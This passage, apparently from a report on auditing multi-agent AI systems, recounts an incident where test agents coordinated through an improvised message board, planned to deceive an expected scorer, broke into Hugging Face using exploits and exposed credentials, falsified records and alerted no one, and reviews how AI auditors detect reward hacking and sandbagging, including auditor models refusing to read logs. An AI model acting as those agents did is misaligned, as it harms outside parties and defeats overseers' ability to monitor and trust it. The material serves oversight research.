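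Now suppose both agents merely follow a timetable, booking mornings one day and afternoons the next, and V is whether the morning clinic is full. Each agent's choice predicts tomorrow's outcome perfectly, so S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The score penalises this kind of common cause, but it can also hide real coordination if the agents' actions overlap a great deal. It can't exclude every common cause either, since a manager who told both agents where to book each day could produce the alternating clashes.

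Riedl tested the method on a guessing game. Ten agents each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" in the same way, the total swings too far in the other direction, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

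The main experiment had 600 groups based on GPT-4.1. To test whether a score reflected the agents' behaviour as a group, Riedl compared it with scores from altered data:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Mix up which agent made which guess | Whether the pattern depends on agents keeping distinct roles |
| Shift the agents' series of guesses in time relative to one another | Whether each agent's own habits are enough to explain the pattern |
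| Remove the trend over time | Whether the agents only seem coordinated because they all change in the same direction |
| Compare with a model that has no synergy between agents | Whether separate reactions to the feedback could explain the result |

After these corrections, the scores were still above zero overall. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made their roles more distinct and the group's behaviour more predictable, but did not significantly change how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better. Coordination in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself, and it is not evidence of intent.

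The method is of little use for one wrong letter. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant result on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and the effect became clear only when Riedl pooled many groups. He also used only one task, and his main measure of synergy examined agents in pairs, so it could miss patterns that appear only among three or more. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more variables, according to Riedl and Rosas, and researchers disagree about how to define redundancy. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

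A hospital with 200 discharges a day might have enough data to look for patterns in its booking agents. The most convincing control would be to run the agents on a simulated calendar with the same patients, instructions and model, but without letting them see one another's bookings. If the score stayed the same, a shared model or shared data would be enough to explain it. If it fell, the agents were probably coordinating through the calendar.

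### Why the agents' own accounts are weak evidence

An auditor could simply ask the agents what they did and who was responsible. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with behaviour. They created 800 agents from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and gave each a cautious, neutral or risk-seeking character. Each agent repeatedly chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, the agents played 60 rounds in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result equally. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

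The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game. In both groups, partners moved towards each other's choices. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved towards them. The agents responded only weakly to the distance and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. Someone who saw only the average choices would have missed this difference.

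Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents did so less. People who gave their partner's interests more weight when choosing tended to show less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, once the researchers allowed for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's account of responsibility was therefore almost no guide to how much it considered its partner, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

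The study used one model, one game and ratings on a five-point scale, so a newer model that explains itself in words might do better. People's accounts were also a poor guide, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. But an auditor can ask a nurse what she remembers, whereas an agent questioned a week later has only the text the hospital gives it. If the writing agent says the booking agent supplied the wrong date, the auditor should check this claim against the messages and the calendar's history.

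## The audit of about 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test coordinated through a shared server that nobody had set up for messaging. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's findings and methods, so outsiders can judge the audit as well as the incident.

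### The incident

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

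OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same package server, where they could see traces of one another's requests. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on this server and put a request for help in a folder's name. Others found the folder and did the same. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

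According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task by working out its flag. However, they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and on 11 July they turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. They got in by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software and using account credentials that people had left exposed online.

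Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

Nobody had designed these agents as a multi-agent system, but they became one because they shared a server. A log of the official channels between agents would therefore have been empty. An organisation that runs many separate agents on shared software could need to audit them for coordination without knowing it.

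### Three visits and a growing set of transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

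On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and later another 200. A full copy of the message board arrived late on the final day. They wrote a draft but said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested the selection by drawing 100 random messages from the board, then looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. If the audit had ended there, its account of who led the attack would have relied on a partial set of transcripts chosen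 by OpenAI, whose own agents had carried out the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. This rule left far less room for judgement about which agents mattered. The search found 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones, which brought the total to about 1,300.

The investigators used the larger set to correct some mistakes. They had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was part of the names of two agents, one that had founded the board and one that had organised much of the work on it.

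### Reducing the board to a readable record

The copy of the board contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started beginning their messages with "zz", and about 1.2 million entries began this way. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the other 18.8 million. Most were related to cheating on security tasks, but they did not look like deliberate communication.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Each entry had a character limit, so agents split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators sorted the entries by patterns in the text and put the pieces back together, which left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer.

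| Type of entry, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "veto" | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161, in 972,978 pieces |
| Unclassified, probably mostly pieces of files | 75,169 |

The first three rows add up to 63,363, so the figure of 63,000 messages seems to leave out the coordination notes and automated logs. Including those, there were about 70,000 messages, not counting the files.

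### Who wrote what, who read it, and when

Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message was weak evidence of who had written it. To identify the author, the investigators used AI agents, also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts for the tool call that had created the message. They needed a different method to find readers, because the copy of the board held only what agents had posted. The model went through each transcript in sections and listed, for each section, up to five important messages that the agent had written and up to ten that it had read and acted on. Matching the two lists showed which agents had relied on which messages.

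This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board held. Wijk and colleagues suspect that many were failed attempts to post, for instance because the message was too long, and that others were duplicates. The collection is therefore useful for following a conversation but not for counting messages.

The tracing also made the auditors more confident that a name usually belonged to the same agent throughout. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then began using digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. However, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

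Establishing the order of events took more work. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not recover them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time T₁ at step a and time T₂ at step b, they dated a step k between them to

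t(k) = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (k − a) / (b − a).

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 40 and 14:10 at step 60. The formula puts step 50 at 14:05. It treats all steps as equally long, so if step 41 was a download that took eight minutes, the true time would be about 14:09.

To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so this test is a poor guide to accuracy in long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The known times were within seconds of the true ones, and the estimates were within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to reconstruct how the attack grew over a day, but not to tell which of two agents acted first when their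 actions were a minute apart.

### Testing whether the record was complete

With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93. For another six, they could identify the likely agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it. They could not trace the remaining message to an agent or an action.

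They concluded that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The second figure fits the sample well, but the first is a little optimistic for a sample of this size, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share from about 94.6% to nearly 100%. A separate estimate, based on how long the restarts lasted, suggested that the restarts had erased 3% to 4% of the activity, which is consistent with the sample.

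A more basic limit of the test is that it can show whether the transcripts cover the board, but not how much of the coordination took place there. The agents also exchanged messages in other parts of the server, and shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their own scans suggested that the other routes carried a small minority of the messages.

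Someone could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues think changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but cannot rule them out.

### What the investigators found about coordination

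One agent acted as something like an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. When the board's founder was running out of budget, it handed its notes to this newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent divided the work on deceiving the scorer among other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Using two ways of counting assignments, the investigators estimate that the newer agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it, but the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

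Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They claimed ownership of tasks and asked others to hold off or object. This sometimes worked. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. In another case, an agent announced that it would take a risky step unless someone objected, waited about 40 seconds and took it.

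Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved results no single agent could have. Their best evidence is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing. For example, an agent near the end of its budget might run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, so that others could learn from the result. Even so, the agents did not find a general way past the imagined scorer during the period investigated. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

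The count of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read every transcript and labelled those that showed participation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. The model also labelled the reasons that 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or for other agents' work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

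Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone. The investigators estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records, though as far as they could tell, all the falsification was small-scale.

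Much of this evidence comes from chains of thought, in which the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. The coordination was therefore less opaque than if the models had exchanged internal states. It was hard to audit mainly because there was so much of it and the messages were so short. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for ideas about a flaw with "no consumer". According to the agent's transcript, this meant that the program discarded the flaw's output, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. A person who saw only the board would have understood very little, but other agents seem to have understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

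### Computing, money and time

The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the usage was for analysing the board. The three investigators spent six days on site, or 18 person-days, not counting the drafting they did elsewhere. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and OpenAI's staff collected the data.

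The investigators needed a high rate limit (the maximum number of tokens a customer may process per minute) as well as money. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Assuming an average of 5 million, reading all 1,300 once takes 6.5 billion tokens.

| Limit, tokens per minute | One pass over 1,300 transcripts | Twelve passes |
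|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 163 minutes | 32.5 hours |
| 180 million | 36 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| 400 million | 16 minutes | 3.3 hours |

The last column matters because the investigators ran twelve such searches over the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour. At the first limit, the searches alone would have taken most of a two-day visit. These figures leave out the follow-up work, in which the AI agents reread particular transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

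GPT-5.6 Sol has filters against dangerous cybersecurity work, which at first interfered with the investigators' analysis of transcripts that were full of hacking. OpenAI also gave them access to the model without the filters, which an ordinary customer might not get. The investigators describe this access as crucial.

### An analyst from the same model

Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis and checked what they could by hand. They list this reliance as one of the main weaknesses of their work. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified records.

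The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent did not clearly call this deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

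The choice of analyst made this worse, because it used the same model as some of the agents in the attack. An analyst inclined to cooperate with other agents might protect them, and reading hundreds of transcripts about cooperation could strengthen that inclination. The investigators found no case of lying but were not confident they would have noticed one. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But a team of three could not have read this much material in six days, so without the AI analyst the investigation would have been much smaller. Tests on logs with known answers are a better measure of how often AI auditors make such mistakes.

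A second analysis with a model from another company would have been a useful check because it would have removed the conflict of interest, although both models might still have made the same errors.

### What OpenAI controlled

The main limits on the audit came from the agreement. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first message boards, which agents had improvised during training in May, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. It showed agents already using an earlier board, so the investigators could not examine how agents started using the boards.

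The seven questions also left out why training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, and how well OpenAI had investigated. A hospital's auditor would be similarly limited if they could examine what the agents did but not whether the hospital should have stopped them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details about the internal model's training and how often the agents' computers had restarted. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

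The investigators also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test for causes by rerunning the agents with one thing changed. For example, they could see that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, but not whether the same agents would have behaved well with solvable tasks.

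### Objections to the audit, and the reply

Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and some argued that the report should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data, paid for the computing, edited the text and could decide whether to invite the same people again. Some contrasted the audit with transport accident investigations, in which a public body has its own right to the evidence and decides what to publish.

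Wijk and colleagues concede that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they still stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They took no payment other than the computing credits. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice, gave them more data when asked and answered their questions openly. They consider this an excellent precedent.

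Each side has a point about a different part of the work. The findings about what the agents did are fairly robust, because the investigators tested the data for gaps and OpenAI responded to the gaps they found. The agreement did much less to ensure that the investigators asked the right questions. The scope excluded whether OpenAI should have caught the agents earlier, which was the question on which the company had most to lose. Proposals for future investigations would address this by giving outsiders more control over the scope.

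### OpenAI's own account

On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report that the investigators had not seen. It covers much of what their agreement excluded. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

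OpenAI also describes a warning that its staff did not act on. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the server. They replaced it and closed the flaw, and security tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI therefore had evidence that agents were coordinating, but the company misinterpreted it and failed to get it to people who could act on it. Better logging would not have solved either problem.

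OpenAI's figures are good evidence for the investigators' conclusion that impossible tasks helped to start the coordination, although they don't come from a controlled experiment. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the longer OpenAI let them work.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. The labels cannot show which account is right, because nearly all of the 100 agents had both motives and the investigators found the two hard to separate. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. That combination may have been rare, but several OpenAI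 researchers told the investigators that the models involved had generally tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

OpenAI also argues that its normal safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut the likelihood that agents would attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI designed these tests itself after it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

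For an auditor, the most important disagreement is about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. They could also both be true if OpenAI means only that no agent managed to change an entry after it was recorded, since the investigators did not see that happen either. An auditor would have to compare the affected transcripts with a record the agents could not reach to settle the point.

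## How reliably AI models read agent logs

An AI auditor is a language model that reads traces and reports faults or misconduct. It can make mistakes, as the AI analyst in the Hugging Face investigation did. Researchers can measure how often an auditor makes mistakes by giving it transcripts that people have already labelled.

### From a trace to an alarm

Few models can process a long trace at once, so a program first splits it into pieces or has a model summarise it. The auditing model then compares each piece or summary with a written standard, which typically defines the fault and gives examples. The model returns a score and a reason, and a person reads the runs that score above a threshold. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes ready-made tools for this, such as Docent and Inspect Scout.

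People see only a small part of what the models read. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), a model at OpenAI reviews about 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents, with a delay of around 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

Splitting a trace into pieces can hide evidence of a failure. In the warfarin example, an auditor reading one piece at a time can spot the omission only if the patient's record and the summary are in the same piece. Splitting by agent keeps each agent's reasoning together but separates senders from receivers, while splitting by time keeps an exchange together but breaks up long reasoning. Summarising the trace avoids splitting it, but the auditor's summary may leave out warfarin, as the record agent's did.

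Longer traces also produce more false alarms if one suspicious piece is enough to flag the whole run. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of harmless runs with twenty pieces. A version B trace would have more pieces than a trace of one agent doing the same job.

### Tests on labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them and found misconduct or other behaviour of interest in 1,676. METR presumes the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless but expects to be wrong about 6% of them, so it tested its auditors only on the reviewed ones.

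The tests covered two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good result by exploiting the task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a booking agent judged by how many patients have appointments might enter fake ones. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, for instance by making mistakes or giving up early.

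METR found 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. It found no severe unprompted sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

METR's auditor split each transcript, repeated the first five messages in every piece to explain the task, and asked a model for a score from 0 to 10. The best auditors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

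For daily use, the threshold for raising an alarm matters more. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs, and compared the auditors at that rate. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the tests a year later with two models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Misconduct | Caught by METR's best auditors | Caught by the strongest auditors in the rerun |
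|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

Every auditor in the rerun caught OpenAI's o3 model changing a scoring function so that it would always pass. But a year of model improvements barely helped auditors detect sandbagging. One likely reason is that some sandbagging leaves no trace in the agent's actions. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, its auditors got worse at detecting sandbagging but not at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code. METR warns that real sandbagging may look just like the work of a weaker model, and that finding it may require comparing an agent's results across many tasks.

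Auditors also missed obvious cases. An agent told to make a program run faster instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A person who read only this explanation would have thought the auditor had checked.

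Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to read the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A hospital should record a refusal as an unaudited run, because software that only counts alarms would treat it as clean.

These detection rates come from small samples. If METR's test included all 103 examples of reward hacking, a measured rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 92%. METR also cautions that its prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be able to hide misconduct better than these examples do. The rerun is also weaker evidence because METR published 7,179 of the transcripts in 2025, and newer models may have seen them in training.

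### From one agent to several

MALT consists mostly of transcripts of single agents, so the results should apply best to misconduct that one agent commits in its own tool calls, such as entering a false appointment. They are less useful to a hospital looking for harm that no single transcript shows.

In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 of the MAST traces and reported at least one problem in each of the seven multi-agent systems. It often reported that one agent had passed on an error or an uncertain statement and the next had treated it as established fact. The warfarin example follows this pattern, so an AI auditor can at least notice it. The study did not use the existing MAST labels as correct answers, because another model had written them. A program checked that the passages the auditor cited were in the logs, but this does not show whether the auditor's conclusions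 were right or how many problems it missed.

AI judges can perform much worse outside a prepared test. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained faults. Naming the responsible agent and step is harder than flagging a bad run. The AI auditor in TraceElephant named the wrong step in most cases, even with a full trace.

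### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an auditor reads 100,000 runs, of which 0.5% contain misconduct. It detects 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore catches 400 of the 500 bad runs, misses the other 100, and flags 4,975 good runs. Only 400 of its 5,375 alarms, or 7.4%, are correct. People at Anthropic get through thirty summaries a week. At that pace, checking every alarm would take almost three and a half years.

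The same auditor looks far better where misconduct is common:

| Share of runs with misconduct | Correct alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 58% | 46,400 | 2,100 | 96% |

The share in the last row is about the same as the share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. An AI auditor is therefore more useful for investigating runs that are already under suspicion than for watching a system that usually works. In a hospital with 200 discharges a day and misconduct in 0.5% of them, the auditor would raise about 11 alarms a day, and on average fewer than one would be correct.

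The hospital could have a second auditor check every alarm. If the second auditor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 320 correct alarms and about 249 false ones would remain, so 56% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two auditors together would miss 180 bad runs, compared with 100 for the first alone. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since language models often make the same mistakes.

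Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The threshold may also be hard to adjust finely, because METR's auditors scored most transcripts either 0 or 10.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

An auditor that can't identify every bad run can still estimate how many there are. Let π be the true share of bad runs, d the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of runs that the auditor flags. The flagged runs are the bad ones it detects and the good ones it flags by mistake:

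p = dπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (d − f).

In the example, p is 5.375%, so π = (5.375 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. The correction only requires the numbers of false alarms and missed cases to be predictable, but it doesn't identify the 100 bad runs that the auditor missed or the 400 correct alarms among the 5,375.

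Hall and Thompson similarly consider AI auditors extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not yet feasible where catching nearly every case is very important. When misconduct is rare, however, the estimate of how common it is depends heavily on the exact false-positive rate. The next table shows what the formula gives if the hospital assumes rates of 80% and 5% but the true rates differ slightly. The true share of bad runs is 0.5% throughout.

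| True detection rate | True false-positive rate | Runs flagged per 100,000 | Estimated share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5,375 | 0.50% |
| 70% | 5% | 5,325 | 0.43% |
| 90% | 5% | 5,425 | 0.57% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 5,873 | 1.16% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 4,878 | −0.16% |

An error of ten percentage points in the detection rate has little effect on an estimate of misconduct, but an error of half a point in the false-positive rate can more than double the estimate or make it negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific reviews, set negative estimates of this kind to zero. A hospital that did the same might conclude that no misconduct had occurred.

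People have to label many runs to measure an AI auditor's false-positive rate precisely enough. With 1,014 harmless runs, the number that METR reviewed, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. This alone means a margin of error of almost 1.8 points for the estimate that 0.5% of runs contain misconduct. To reduce that margin to 0.25 points, people would have to label more than 50,000 harmless runs. They could get the same precision without an AI auditor by reading about 3,100 randomly chosen runs, provided they recognised misconduct when they saw it.

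The labelled runs must also resemble the runs being audited. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can distort the correction if the auditor makes most of its mistakes on certain kinds of cases. A false-positive rate measured on MALT's software tasks would therefore be of little use in an audit of appointment letters.

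*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also examines another method, which starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the auditor only to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the full set of runs. This method doesn't depend on a separately measured false-positive rate, but in the hospital's example the adjustment would reduce the reading by only about a twentieth, because so few of the alarms are correct. A stricter threshold that produced hardly any false alarms would be better for estimating prevalence, even if the auditor missed more cases.

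Changes in the misconduct rate are easier to measure than the rate itself. If misconduct rose from 0.5% to 1%, the auditor would flag about 5,750 runs per 100,000 instead of 5,375, and each count would normally vary by only about 70 by chance. The hospital would notice the increase even if it did not know the exact rate. But a new version of the auditor, or a change in how agents write their messages, could raise the number of flags just as much, so the hospital should regularly rerun the auditor on a fixed set of labelled runs.

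### A model to label events, a program to check the rules

Many rules concern the order of events, such as the hospital's rule that a nurse must approve each letter before it goes out. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) argue in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that language models are poor at checking such rules over a long log and should only label what happened at each step. Their method, TRAC, leaves checking the rules to a conventional program.

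Someone first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The hospital's rule is

(¬letter) U approved,

which means that no letter goes out until a nurse has approved it. At each step, the language model decides whether "letter" or "approved" is true, and the program rewrites the rule as what must still hold for the rest of the run. If the approval comes first, the rule is satisfied. If the letter comes first, it is violated, and the program reports the steps that led to this verdict. Otherwise the rule stays as it is, and the verdict remains open.

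This method can also detect omissions, such as the risk agent's missing comparison in the warfarin example. A rule could require an agent to compare the summary with the pharmacy's list before any letter goes out. Without that comparison, the letter would violate the rule as soon as it went out.

The hospital's rule must set a deadline for sending a new letter after every cancelled appointment. If it only requires that a letter eventually be sent, a finite log can never show a violation, because the letter might still come.

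Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs directly. The logs came from agents delivering packages, cooking in a text game and doing simulated science experiments. With a small model as labeller, TRAC matched or outperformed much larger judge models. Giving the judges a correct list of what was true at each step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events.

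A second experiment used artificial logs, in which a judge had to decide whether event B followed event A. Smaller models began to make more errors when the events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The leading models could handle this simple rule with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but with a more complex rule they too became less accurate as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when judges had to check up to 20 rules at once. Judges are likely to face both problems in multi-agent traces, because other agents' steps come between related events and each agent has its own rules.

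The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because its logic can express all the rules tested and the correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. The judges in the second experiment also could not use external tools, and a model that wrote its own checking program might do better. TRAC's guarantee depends on correct labels. If a labeller is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a run with 100 labels has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, though many errors would not affect the verdict.

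A hospital could use TRAC for approvals, deadlines and required checks, but it would still need a person or an AI auditor to judge things like whether a summary is fair.

### Auditors from the same developer

If the hospital's agents and its auditor run on models from the same company, the auditor may be too lenient. The clearest evidence comes from models judging their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. In a programming test, models that rated code in a fresh conversation separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they rated code they had just written in the same conversation, the AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92, mainly because they rated incorrect code more favorably.

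The bias appeared when the code was presented in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The writing agent should therefore not check its letter in the same conversation where it wrote it, even if the hospital has only one model. Khullar and colleagues also point out that tests on stored examples can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it is.

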